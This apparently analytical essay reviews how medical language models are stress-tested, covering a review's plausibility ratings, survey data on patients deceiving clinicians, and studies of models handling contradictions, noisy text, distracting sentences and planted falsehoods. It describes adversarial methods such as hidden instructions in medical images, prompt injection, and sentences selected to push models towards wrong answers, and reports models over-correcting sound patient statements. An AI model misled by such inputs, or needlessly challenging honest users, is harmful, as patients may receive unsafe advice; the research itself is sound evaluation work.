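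They then decided whether each study imitated a real clinical situation. To receive a "yes", a study had to use input that "a practicing clinician could plausibly pose" in routine communication or documentation. The input did not have to be correct, because real inputs can be incomplete or wrong. Eleven studies received a "yes" and 19 a "no". The other three were "mixed" because they contained both kinds of test.

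### Three reasons for calling a test implausible

The physicians gave a reason for each of the 19 negative verdicts.

Intentional misrepresentation accounted for 15 of them. This category applies when the main change to the input requires adversarial or deceptive intent, such as when a tester hides instructions in a medical image or asks the model to explain why a wrong exam option is right. The category excludes honest mistakes, such as recall or handover errors, only if the prompt presents the false information as a request for clarification.

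Workflow violation accounted for three. These studies relied on input formats or patterns of interaction that do not occur in any real clinical process.

The remaining study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, 2025), received its verdict because it changes a basic characteristic of the patient, such as sex, without a clinical reason (attribute mutation). The change would be acceptable if the text presented it as a correction or a later update.

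The workflow rule makes most sense for missing data. Suppose a tester wants to know what a model does when a patient's allergies are unknown. The tester could write "Allergies: not documented", which is plausible, or replace the allergy with a mask token, a placeholder that developers use when training some models to guess hidden words. The second input is a workflow violation because clinicians do not write mask tokens. In both cases the model lacks the same fact and should ask about allergies before it recommends an antibiotic. But if the model fails on the second input, the cause may be the symbol rather than the missing fact, so the failure is weak evidence of how the model would handle a real chart.

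The rule does not settle what may be the more common case, in which the chart has no entry at all, as happened at the children's hospital in Perth. A blank is probably harder for a model than the words "not documented", which make the gap explicit. A test that used only those words would count as plausible but could still overestimate how well a model performs on real records.

Attribute mutation is harder to defend as a reason. The review's example, "Please swap the gender in the following text," is an instruction for producing a test item, and the model being tested needs only the finished case. A 60-year-old woman with chest pain is as ordinary a patient as a 60-year-old man with chest pain. Comparing the two is artificial, but each case is realistic unless the swap creates a contradiction, such as a man with an ovarian cyst.

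### Recounting the table

Chang and colleagues published their verdict on every study, so anyone can check the totals. Counting the rows of their table gives these figures.

| Method | Plausible | Mixed | Implausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Adversarial prompts | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| Context variation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Three studies used both misleading and adversarial prompts and so count in two rows.

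The table lists five context-variation studies (15%), while the text gives 12%, which would be four. Five is probably right, because three of the 33 studies are counted twice and the totals add up to the expected 36 only with five.

Chang and colleagues' text and table also differ on expert involvement. The text reports it in 19 studies, but in the table those are only the studies whose experts matched the medical field being tested. Five more involved someone from another specialty, a partly matching group or a medical student. Chang and colleagues are disappointed that only eight of the 19 were plausible, but that is 42%, compared with three of the other 14 studies (21%). Having the right experts may have helped, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

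The review's definition of misleading prompts requires a clinically plausible scenario, yet the physicians judged five of the 16 studies in that category implausible, all because of intentional misrepresentation.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a tester could describe a believable patient and then make an odd request, such as asking the model to justify a wrong diagnosis. But that explanation doesn't fit all five studies. One of them, *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?* (Safrai, 2024), compared ChatGPT's performance on medical exam questions with and without distractions. Doctors and patients often make small talk, which would appear in a transcript of a consultation and needn't misrepresent anything.

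DAS, the automated attacker that changed laboratory values to impossible numbers, is also among the five. The verdict of "implausible" seems right here, but the label "misleading" does not. The published version, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, describes the robustness test as an "adversarial audit".

### Judging the tester or the input

The physicians do not seem to have applied the intent rule consistently. They judged *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity* (Shoval, 2025) plausible, although its method depends on deception. It was modelled on the experiments of the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had actors deliberately give wrong answers to see whether a volunteer would go along with them. The physicians also gave a "yes" to the 2024 workshop at which participants looked for prompts that would draw harmful answers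 from a model, the only study with adversarial prompts to receive one. In both cases they probably found the prompts realistic and disregarded the testers' purpose.

Judging plausibility from the prompts is better than judging it from the tester's intent, because the model never sees the tester's reasons. Under a strict intent rule, the sentence "No penicillin allergy" would be plausible as a copying error but implausible if a tester typed it. The rule would also exclude nearly every planted falsehood, because the tester knows the statement is false. The physicians did not apply the rule that strictly, since they accepted *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, 2025), which consists of patient questions with false assumptions built in.

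Four of the 11 studies rated plausible used multiple-choice questions. Clinicians do not normally give a colleague a list of options when they ask for advice, so the rating in those cases must apply to the change the testers made rather than to the whole input.

If all five disputed studies counted as plausible, the total would rise from 11 to 16, or just under half. That is an upper limit for this group, since at least DAS should not be reclassified. Most of the adversarial studies would probably remain implausible under either approach, because no clinician hides instructions in an image. Even on a generous recount, about half or more of the published tests do not closely resemble routine clinical work.

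### Do patients deceive clinicians?

Surveys suggest that deception is more common in clinics than the intent rule's wording implies, which makes the rule matter more. However, most of these surveys measure whether people have ever deceived a clinician, not how often.

Much of this deception consists of leaving things out. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples. In the younger sample, 81.1% had at some time withheld at least one of seven kinds of medically relevant information from a clinician, as had 61.4% of the sample aged 50 and over. They most often withheld their disagreement with the clinician's recommendation, but 15.5% of the younger sample and 10.4% of the older one had deliberately not mentioned a medication they took. Patients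 usually withheld information to avoid being judged or lectured, not to mislead software. Even so, a model checking their prescriptions would receive an incomplete drug list with no sign that anything was missing.

Patients also tell outright lies. O'Connor and Frias (2025), in *Lying to your doctor*, asked 307 American adults whether they had lied to their doctor in the past year. Over half of both the younger and older groups said they had lied about exercise and about food. Younger adults were more likely than older ones to have lied about drugs and cigarettes.

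Other patients lie to obtain something, which is closer to what an attacker does. Partly to prevent this, Britain's pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, barred prescribers from relying on an online questionnaire alone for high-risk medicines, in guidance announced in *Online pharmacies to strengthen safeguards to prevent unsafe supply of medicines* (2025). Before supplying a weight-loss drug, the prescriber must independently verify the person's weight, height or body mass index.

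A Japanese case shows what can happen without such a check. *Starvation ketosis following self-administered tirzepatide obtained via online services* (Yasui-Furukori, Tasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-year-old woman who reportedly told an online medical service that she was overweight, although her body mass index was 17.9, which is underweight. She obtained tirzepatide, a drug that strongly suppresses appetite, and her weight fell from 47 kg to 41 kg in two months. She arrived at hospital as an emergency, vomiting repeatedly and close to fainting, and a psychiatrist later diagnosed anorexia nervosa.

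She may not have lied. Her doctors did not have the full record of what she told the service, and they found that she had a distorted body image, so she may have believed what she said. Measuring her weight would have revealed the error either way.

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers"*, McDonald and Carlson (2013) analysed 146.1 million opioid prescriptions that American pharmacies dispensed in 2008. They estimated that 0.7% of buyers belonged to an extreme group, presumably doctor shoppers, who obtained an average of 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers. Their behaviour resembles that of an attacker who repeats a request until a model complies. However, the data are old and do not show what patients said to get the prescriptions. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, a study from Quebec, points out that people may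 also see several prescribers for convenience or because of price.

Patients' accounts provide some of the missing evidence. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, some participants said they had exaggerated pain to get stronger medicine, and one said they would do so to get a doctor's note.

### How common is feigned illness?

*Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,003 people, mostly students and members of the public. About a third (341) admitted having feigned symptoms or an illness at some time. Participants most often named sick leave from work or education as the reason people feign. The symptoms they most often said they would feign themselves were headaches and other pain, and more than half of all participants said they chose their symptoms because they were easy to fake. Some of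 the reported feigning may have been aimed at an employer or a teacher, so the one-third figure is not a rate for medical consultations.

Estimates of how often patients feign symptoms vary with what they stand to gain. *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* reports that malingering (feigning for an external reward) ranges from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in some forensic settings. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* puts the rate in emergency departments at more than 20%. *Feigning ADHD and stimulant misuse among Dutch university students* reports that between 15% and 48% of North American college students assessed for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) show signs of exaggerated or feigned symptoms, and that easy access to stimulants is one of the main motives.

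These percentages probably overstate how often people deceive deliberately. *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* explains that a person can give an account that isn't credible without knowing it.

Rates of diagnosis in medical records are far lower. Berlot, Pollak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder*, searched an international network of electronic records. They found a code for malingering in the records of 0.17% of patients after a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis, 0.42% after recurrent depression and 1.36% after functional neurological disorder, which causes real symptoms, such as seizures or weakness, through a problem in how the nervous system works.

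Doctors rarely feel sure enough to record malingering, so its true rate is probably higher than the recorded rate. But some malingering codes may be unfair. Among patients with functional neurological disorder, the code was more common for Black patients and for those with a history of stigmatised infections such as HIV. Berlot and colleagues regard this as possible evidence of clinician bias. An entry that calls an honest patient a malingerer is a misleading clinical input, so tests of whether a model can detect lying patients should also include honest patients whom a doctor has wrongly labelled.

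### Deceiving a machine

All of this evidence concerns human listeners or forms, and patients may treat software differently. Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, interviewed 14 health professionals and 12 patients in Sweden who had used an automated chat that sorts people by urgency. Both groups said their trust in the program depended partly on whether patients could and would describe their symptoms accurately, because its report was limited to what patients told it. The study did not measure how often patients misled the program. The program was also a statistical model of symptoms and diseases, not a language model. But patients who want to see a doctor sooner have a reason to exaggerate to any system that helps set the order.

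Software might instead make people more honest, because a machine seems less likely to judge them. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, tested this idea with 373 people who imagined a mental health consultation. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in the room, 4.23 with a doctor on a screen and 3.85 with a chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen was not statistically significant, and many participants who read the on-screen doctor's messages thought a machine had written them. The experiment suggests that people disclose less on a screen than in person, but it does not show that the chatbot itself caused the difference.

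O'Connor and Frias, by contrast, found that 37% of participants expected to be more honest if they wrote their concerns down before an appointment, while 24% expected to be more honest in conversation. Both studies asked about imagined visits, so neither measured what patients actually disclose.

Some developers already treat concealment as part of normal care. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a system that simulates psychiatric interviews in which patients may hide or exaggerate symptoms. Simulated patients who hide symptoms play down their distress with phrases such as "kind of" and "mostly fine", and avoid saying how often it occurs or how severe it is. A robustness test built from these interviews might fail the review's intent rule, even though psychiatrists would recognise the behaviour.

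### What can the review say in reply?

Chang and colleagues have good grounds for judging plausibility by what a practising clinician might ask, since clinicians who consult a tool for help rarely try to defeat it. Their rules also allow for the ordinary ways in which false information gets into a prompt, including poor recall and bad handovers. They say that adversarial tests are essential for finding technical failures, and they want testers to use them alongside clinically plausible ones. On this reading, "implausible" means only that a test does not estimate performance in routine use by clinicians.

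That is a reasonable defence of most of the 15 verdicts, but the exception for honest mistakes is too narrow. A clinician can pass on a patient's lie in good faith. If a patient tells a doctor that she is overweight and the doctor types it into a decision-support tool, nobody is trying to defeat the tool, but the patient may have lied. Adding patients' lies to the list, alongside recall errors and handover mistakes, would fix this.

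Another problem is that the exception covers only requests for clarification. Clinicians who doubt a piece of information may well ask about it, but those who believe it will state it as fact, which is when a model's challenge would be most useful. A false allergy history stated as fact therefore falls outside the exception, even if it came from a simple copying error.

The defence also assumes that the user is a clinician. *Cancer-Myth* uses patients' questions, and another study that the physicians judged plausible tested advice for patients with acid reflux. The physicians had evidently accepted that patients use these models in practice, and some patients have motives for misleading a chatbot that clinicians do not have.

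### Limits of the review

Chang and colleagues describe their three-level code as preliminary and suggest that later researchers use a finer scale with several items. Each study received a single rating, so one with hundreds of realistic prompts and a few strange ones could be coded "mixed" along with one that had the opposite balance. The review team, mainly medical professionals, acknowledges that it may have understood the computer science less well.

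One of the 11 studies the review judged plausible was written by four of the review's own five authors, including the specialist who settled disagreements and one of the two physicians who coded the studies. The review also cites it as an example of good practice. The judgment may well be correct, but someone who had not worked on the study should have made it.

At the time of the search, 20 of the 33 studies were preprints, 17 of them on a single server. Journals have since published several, including DAS and the study by Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. The search is also more than a year old, and most of the studies it found had appeared in the nine months before it.

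Chang and colleagues did not formally appraise the quality of the studies, because they wanted to map methods rather than combine results. Inclusion among the 11 therefore does not guarantee that a study is sound. A tester can write realistic prompts but use too few of them, or grade the answers against a faulty key.

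## How do models respond to incomplete, contradictory and noisy inputs?

Everyday wording and abbreviations usually reduce language models' accuracy only slightly. Missing facts and contradictions reduce it more, and a single irrelevant sentence can reduce it surprisingly far if it suggests a wrong diagnosis. This ordering is rough because the tests had different designs, and all the models tested are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

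### How common are these defects?

Real clinical text is full of shorthand and irrelevant talk. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Malaysian electronic notes in which 19% of all words were abbreviations, and a finding that less than 20% of the words in medical conversations are medically significant. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health searches contain typing errors.

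These figures count different things (words and searches), so they cannot show which defect is most common. They do show that an exam question with perfect spelling and no irrelevant sentences is unlike most clinical text. Factual errors are also common in some records. For example, nearly a third of the AI-drafted notes described earlier contained a verified error.

### Missing information

The most direct evidence on what happens when ordinary people describe a medical problem to a model comes from a randomised trial. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

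When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

Missing details explain only part of this gap. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out relevant information. Yet the model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of all conversations. Accuracy fell from about 95% to near 70% when a person supplied the information, and then to below 35% when that person had to give a final answer. Incomplete descriptions can account for at most the first drop. The second, larger drop happened because people did not pick out or adopt the right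 suggestion.

The participants were also healthy people relaying a scenario they had read. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might leave out a detail that any scenario would include.

*MediQ* (2024) tested whether models ask for missing information, as a doctor can. It split exam cases into separate facts, gave a model only the opening details, and let the model either answer or question a simulated patient. Simply prompting models to ask questions made their clinical reasoning worse. Accuracy improved when models also assessed their own confidence and held back from answering when it was low, but it remained below their accuracy on complete cases.

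The effect of incomplete input also depends on the model and on which facts are missing. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku became less accurate when patient data were incomplete, but behaved consistently across types of missing information. Gemini 1.5 Flash was more sensitive to gaps in the patient's history.

As with the missing words in the Almanac study, the missing fact may be essential. A test that scores only the final diagnosis will mark a model wrong for asking about it.

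### Contradictions and false beliefs in consultations

Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, built the most useful test so far of how models handle difficult but sincere patients. Their benchmark, CPB-Bench, contains 692 consultations in which a patient does one of four things:

- **Contradiction (91 cases).** The patient makes two incompatible statements about the same medical fact. The model fails if it uses the information without resolving the conflict.
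- **Factual inaccuracy (65 cases).** The patient states a false medical claim as fact. The model fails if it accepts the claim without correcting it.
- **Self-diagnosis (275 cases).** The patient proposes a diagnosis or treatment, perhaps after reading about it online. The model fails if it adopts the idea without checking it.
- **Care resistance (261 cases).** The patient refuses or questions the recommended care. The model fails if it gives way without exploring the refusal.

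Of the 692 consultations, 595 are in Chinese and come from two online medical services. The other 97 are English role-plays. GPT-4o searched the transcripts for candidate cases, two of the researchers reviewed each one, and a third settled disagreements.

In the main test, a model reads the conversation up to the difficult remark and writes the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and the researchers checked every flag. They confirmed 68 failures (9.8% of cases) for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of eleven models, and two (0.3%) for GPT-5, the strongest.

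Contradictions make up 13% of the benchmark but account for 100 of the 189 confirmed failures. Across all eleven models, the failure rate was 10% on contradictions, 3.5% on false claims, and about 1% on self-diagnosis and care resistance.

These low rates may be misleading, because Li and colleagues counted only failures that GPT-4o had flagged. To check GPT-4o's accuracy, they reviewed all 252 replies it had flagged and 440 it had passed. They confirmed 189 of the flags, so 63 were wrong, and reported an accuracy of 77.89%. If that figure pools all 692 reviewed replies, GPT-4o also missed about 90 failures among the 440. Li and colleagues do not give this breakdown, and the figure may be a different kind of average. But if the calculation is right and the 440 were typical of the replies GPT-4o passed, the true failure counts are several times higher than the published ones.

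### Constructed contradictions

Li and colleagues also edited real conversations about infants so that a parent contradicts themselves, for example by saying both that the baby has not vomited and that the baby vomits frequently. They wrote 50 pairs of contradictory statements and tested each pair in both orders. The totals below assume one run per pair in each order, which fits the published counts, but the article does not state the denominator. The table covers the nine models that clearly appear in both tests.

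| Model | Contradictions in real or role-played consultations (of 91) | Constructed, symptom stated last (of 50) | Constructed, reassurance stated last (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 | 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking | 8 | 30 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 24 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 6 | 24 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 6 | 15 |
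| Qwen3-32B-Instruct | 3 | 31 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 9 | 15 |

GPT-5 mishandled 2% of the contradictions in the original consultations but 24% of the constructed ones. Qwen3-32B-Instruct did almost as well as GPT-5 on the original consultations but failed on more than half of the constructed cases.

The difference is probably partly because the contradictions in the constructed cases are more serious and stark. In one original example, a patient asked about illness and hospital stays says no, then apologises and mentions a caesarean section. She has corrected herself, so a doctor could reasonably carry on. In another, a parent says the baby has had a little millet porridge but no complementary foods, perhaps not counting thin porridge as food. The constructed cases leave less room for such readings, and many concern seizures, breathing trouble or bleeding. The researchers also wrote them to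 reproduce a failure they had already seen, which makes these inputs adversarial as well as misleading.

The order of the statements hardly affected how often the ten models in this test failed (247 failures when the symptom came last and 250 when the reassurance came last), but it did affect how they failed. When the symptom came last, models mostly assumed that the baby was ill, which is the safer mistake. When the reassurance came last, they ignored the conflict or assumed that the baby was well in 151 cases, compared with 63 in the other order. The overall failure rate therefore understates the risk of a bad reply when a parent mentions a seizure and then plays it down.

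In another set of edited conversations, the patient reports an alarming measurement as if it were fine. In the original example, a patient with diabetes said that it was under control and gave a blood sugar of eight hundred, far above the normal range. Of 50 such values, Llama-3.3-70B failed to challenge 35, GPT-4 31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nine and Gemini 2.5 Flash two. Llama usually told the patient that the value was normal or reassuring, while GPT-4o-mini more often ignored it. The totals are more informative than the breakdown by severity because the severity labels are uneven. The "life-threatening" group includes both a heart rate of 3 beats per minute and a breathing rate of 25, which is raised but much less alarming.

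### Do models recover, and do better prompts help?

Li and colleagues continued all 189 failed conversations with a simulated patient to see whether the models would correct their poor first replies. The models corrected only four. The simulated patient was instructed to stick to what the original patient had said, so it was unlikely to point out the problem, whereas a real parent might repeat the worrying symptom if the doctor ignored it.

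The researchers then tried four changes to the prompt. One asked the model to reason step by step. Another described all four patient behaviours and how to respond to each. A third had the model check the patient's latest message for problems before replying, and the last had it review and revise its own draft. To measure side effects, they ran the same prompts on 352 ordinary patient turns and counted unnecessary corrections, meaning replies that challenged a patient who had said nothing wrong. These are the totals across all eleven models.

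| Prompt | Failures flagged in 7,612 difficult turns | Unnecessary corrections in 3,872 ordinary turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 252 | 21 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 299 | 51 |
| Instructions for all four behaviours | 66 | 456 |
| Assess the patient's message first | 102 | 343 |
| Review own draft | 212 | 128 |

The two prompts that prevented the most failures also caused the most unnecessary corrections. With instructions for all four behaviours, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly challenged the patient in 141 of the 352 ordinary turns. GPT-5 did so in only six, but it had only three flagged failures without the instructions and one with them. Asking GPT-5 to assess the patient's message first increased both its failures and its unnecessary corrections.

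Li and colleagues call the detailed instructions an "oracle" and doubt that they would generalise, because the developer would need to know the type of failure in advance. But the instructions don't specify which behaviour is present, so a developer could use them unchanged. The rise in unnecessary corrections is a more serious obstacle, since most of what patients say contains no contradiction or false claim.

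GPT-4o alone judged these replies, so the table is less reliable than the human-checked counts. The researchers did all the human annotation themselves, and they suggest involving clinicians in future. The benchmark may also over-represent obvious cases. The researchers estimate that GPT-4o found 97% of the difficult behaviours in the transcripts, based on 20 missed cases in a sample of 372 conversations in which it had found none. That estimate seems to treat the sample as if it included all such conversations. If there were many more, the number of missed cases would grow in proportion, and subtle contradictions seem the most likely to be missed.

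### False assumptions inside a question

A false belief is harder to notice when the patient builds it into a question instead of stating it. For example, a patient whose cancer is still treatable might ask how to prepare for life without treatment. A model can answer that question kindly and accurately without correcting the dangerous assumption.

In *Cancer-Myth*, by Zhu and colleagues, cancer specialists first read models' answers to questions from real patients. The answers were generally accurate but often left false assumptions uncorrected. The researchers then built a set of 585 physician-verified questions that contain false assumptions. In the updated version of the study, no model, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected the false assumptions in more than 43% of the questions.

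This result is far worse than the 3.5% failure rate on false claims in CPB-Bench, probably largely because the questions were chosen differently. *Cancer-Myth* is an adversarial dataset, built to contain questions that models get wrong, whereas the false claims in CPB-Bench came up in ordinary consultations and role-plays. The 43% figure therefore does not estimate how often models correct patients' typical false assumptions.

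Zhu and colleagues also tested for over-correction, using 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained no false assumption. An optimised warning prompt raised the correction rate on the original questions to 80%. But with that prompt, models claimed to find a false assumption in 41% of the sound questions, and their performance on other medical tests fell by about a tenth. CPB-Bench found the same trade-off with different models, patients and prompts, so it is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

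### Typing errors, tone and formatting

Studies of noisy text disagree about how much harm it does. Joshi tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model trained on biomedical text. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, identifying the type of disease in medical abstracts, and answering questions about medical notes. The texts had typing errors, missing words, or words replaced by others that sound the same (such as "decease" for "disease"). In 151 of 270 results, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. Deleting words did the most harm and typing errors the least.

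Joshi concludes that the models were notably robust, but the remaining 119 results (44%) were worse by more than 5%, and in 15 of them performance fell to less than half its original level. Each condition in the two classification tasks appears four times among the 270 results, once for each measure of performance, so the results are not all separate experiments. Some of the noise was extreme, with errors in half the characters of a text. But sorting tweets and abstracts is easier than advising a patient, so the study provides little evidence about whether a misspelled message leads to unsafe advice.

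Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, took around 200 patient messages, some from Reddit and others written by GPT-4 for simulated cancer patients, and changed only their style or format. Four models (GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered each version. The researchers recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

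To allow for random variation, the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that appeared. Advice about managing at home changed 7.0 percentage points more often with typing errors than on a rerun. The difference was 6.4 points for extra spaces, 5.4 for capital letters and 12.9 for more colourful, dramatic language.

The changes tended to make models recommend less care. Colourful language increased the rate at which models wrongly told people to manage at home by 5.9 percentage points, extra spaces by 3.1 and typing errors by 1.8. Overall accuracy barely changed, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden the shift towards undertreatment. With extra spaces in the input, models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

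These results are weaker because a small model, Llama-3-8B, both wrote the colourful versions and classified all the replies, although the researchers checked samples of both by hand. While making the language more dramatic, the model may have changed how serious some symptoms seemed. The extra spaces and capital letters do not carry this risk, because simple text rules produced them.

The team also ran 1,333 diagnostic cases as conversations with simulated patients, and every change they tried lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. Swapping the patient's gender, adding typing errors and switching to lower case each lowered accuracy by about 7 points. It would be odd for such different changes to do almost equal harm, so the drops may share a cause, such as a difference in how the original and altered cases were run or scored.

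Doctors also react to how patients write, so expecting a model's answers to stay exactly the same may be too high a standard. According to *The MedPerturb Dataset*, models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or style of language changed but the clinical content did not.

### Lay language and the wording of requests

Replacing medical terms with everyday ones seems to do little harm. Zhao and Yang tested this on four small models with 300 questions each, and average accuracy fell by 1.4 points, from 63.4% to 61.9%. GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy did not fall. Adding a false health claim to the same questions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, even when a label warned that evidence did not support the claim.

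Some failures don't show up in the average. In one exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, two of the four models switched to a wrong answer after everyday phrases replaced the names of blood tests. The new wording made it harder to match the terms in the question with those in the answer options, a problem that would not arise in a real conversation.

Adding abbreviations or rewriting formal cases in a looser style did little harm to most of the nine models that Cai and colleagues tested. Emotional tone also appears to have only a modest effect. In *Green Shielding* (2026), adding a sentence of urgency and anxiety, or turning the case into a first-person account, had smaller effects than changes to content or format. Hiding the multiple-choice options did much more harm, reducing accuracy on MedQA by 22.2%.

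Most of these tests measure diagnoses, which may vary less than treatment recommendations. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three models that run on a single workstation, using six invented emergency cases that each unfolded in three stages. It used 21 versions of the request, differing in features such as politeness, urgency and length. In every comparison, the models' recommended actions changed more than their diagnoses did. At the final stage, rewording the request changed the top recommended action 25% to 58% of the time, depending on the model and settings.

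Some of this switching may be random variation. Harada did not assess whether any answer was correct, and changing which treatment comes first is not necessarily a mistake, since oxygen and antibiotics may both be urgent in an emergency. Still, a test that checks only the diagnosis could miss much of a model's instability.

### Irrelevant sentences

Patients mention their relatives' illnesses and make jokes, and software that transcribes consultations may record all of it. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) added one distracting sentence of this kind to each MedQA question. Some sentences used a medical word in a non-medical sense, and others described a bystander's medical problem. Accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 17.9 points across 29 models. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, and general-purpose open models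 lost almost 11. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the most resistant.

In one question, a man arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and a smell of alcohol. A sentence added to the question says that a friend of his aunt carries candy because she gets low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated this as evidence that the patient had low blood sugar and chose hypoglycaemia over alcohol intoxication.

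The test makes distraction more likely than it would be in a clinic, because GPT-4o wrote each sentence around a term from one of the wrong options. Exam questions also rarely contain irrelevant details, so a model that has learned from exams may treat every sentence as relevant. In another case, GPT-4o called a patient's joke about a novel a "hint".

Cai and colleagues found that irrelevant text lowered scores even when the questions had no answer options. They scattered ten irrelevant sentences through each of 512 diagnostic cases, and a clinician who checked a tenth of the cases agreed that the additions were medically irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop among nine models. A single irrelevant sentence lowered its score to 35.4%. When the researchers replaced the sentences with blank space of the same length, the score stayed at 39.0%, so the drop came from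 the meaning of the sentences rather than the extra length. Larger models such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 lost relatively little.

Useful text can distract models too. Vishwanath and colleagues gave models a paragraph from a standard medical textbook, chosen by software for its similarity to the question. The effect ranged from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. Developers often add reference material to make medical models more reliable, so they should test whether it helps their own system.

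The loss depends heavily on how testers choose the irrelevant sentence. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) used the same two kinds of sentence but had a model write eight candidates for each wrong option, then kept the one that pushed that model most strongly towards a wrong answer. Selecting sentences this way makes them adversarial inputs by the definitions used here. Nine other open models lost 7 to 13 points with the original sentences from 2025 and about 20 to 30 points with the selected ones. The selected sentences are no stranger than the originals. One mentions that an aunt's parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, in a question where "teardrop cells" is a wrong option. Two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the sentence changed the right answer.

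Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information hardly helped in either study. In the parrot example, Llama-3.1-8B called the remark a red herring in its written reasoning but still used it as a clue. Hong and colleagues had more success by intervening inside the model. Their method finds the sentence with the most influence on the answer, checks whether the model's internal representation of it fits the rest of the case, and blocks the model from using the sentence if it does not. Accuracy on the selected sentences rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points in three models, but accuracy on unaltered MedQA questions fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points. This side effect was less predictable on a second exam, where one model lost 4.0 points and another gained slightly. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so a hospital that rents a commercial model could not apply it.

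## What happens when a tester plants a plausible falsehood?

Language models often accept a falsehood that a tester plants in a clinical text. In the main tests of 2025 and 2026, most failure rates fell between about 20% and 80%. The rates depended on who the statement seemed to come from, whether a true statement accompanied it, and what the testers counted as a failure. These inputs are hard to classify as either misleading or adversarial, because the statement could occur in ordinary care but the tester added it to make the model fail.

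### An invented detail in a short case

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 300 physician-validated vignettes, each containing one fictitious laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. A model failed if it elaborated on the fictitious detail, for example by explaining what a high result on the non-existent test would mean. The researchers called planting such a detail an adversarial hallucination attack.

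The researchers ran six models with default settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and with the temperature set to zero, which removes most random variation from a model's answers. The average failure rate was 66% by default and 44% with the hallucination-reducing prompt. GPT-4o did best, failing 53% of the time by default and 23% with that prompt. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, so chance variation between runs was probably not the main cause of the failures. The published range of 50% to 82% across models must leave out the runs with the hallucination-reducing prompt, since GPT-4o's 23% is below it.

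The vignettes came in short and long versions with the same medical content, and models were slightly more likely to fail on the short ones. The study produced 5,400 outputs, or 300 for each model in each condition, so the 300 vignettes probably include both versions of 150 distinct cases.

An invented entity makes scoring easier because every claim about it is unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used the same idea in 45 of the 100 orthodontics questions they put to five models. But they objected to counting every unsupported statement equally, because a clinician acting on an invented treatment protocol is quite different from one reading an invented citation. The same objection applies to the 66%, since a model that repeats a fake test's name in a list does less damage than one that bases a prescription on it.

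Invented entities are also less realistic than false facts. Clinicians do not order nonexistent tests, although bad dictation or an AI scribe could garble the name of a real one.

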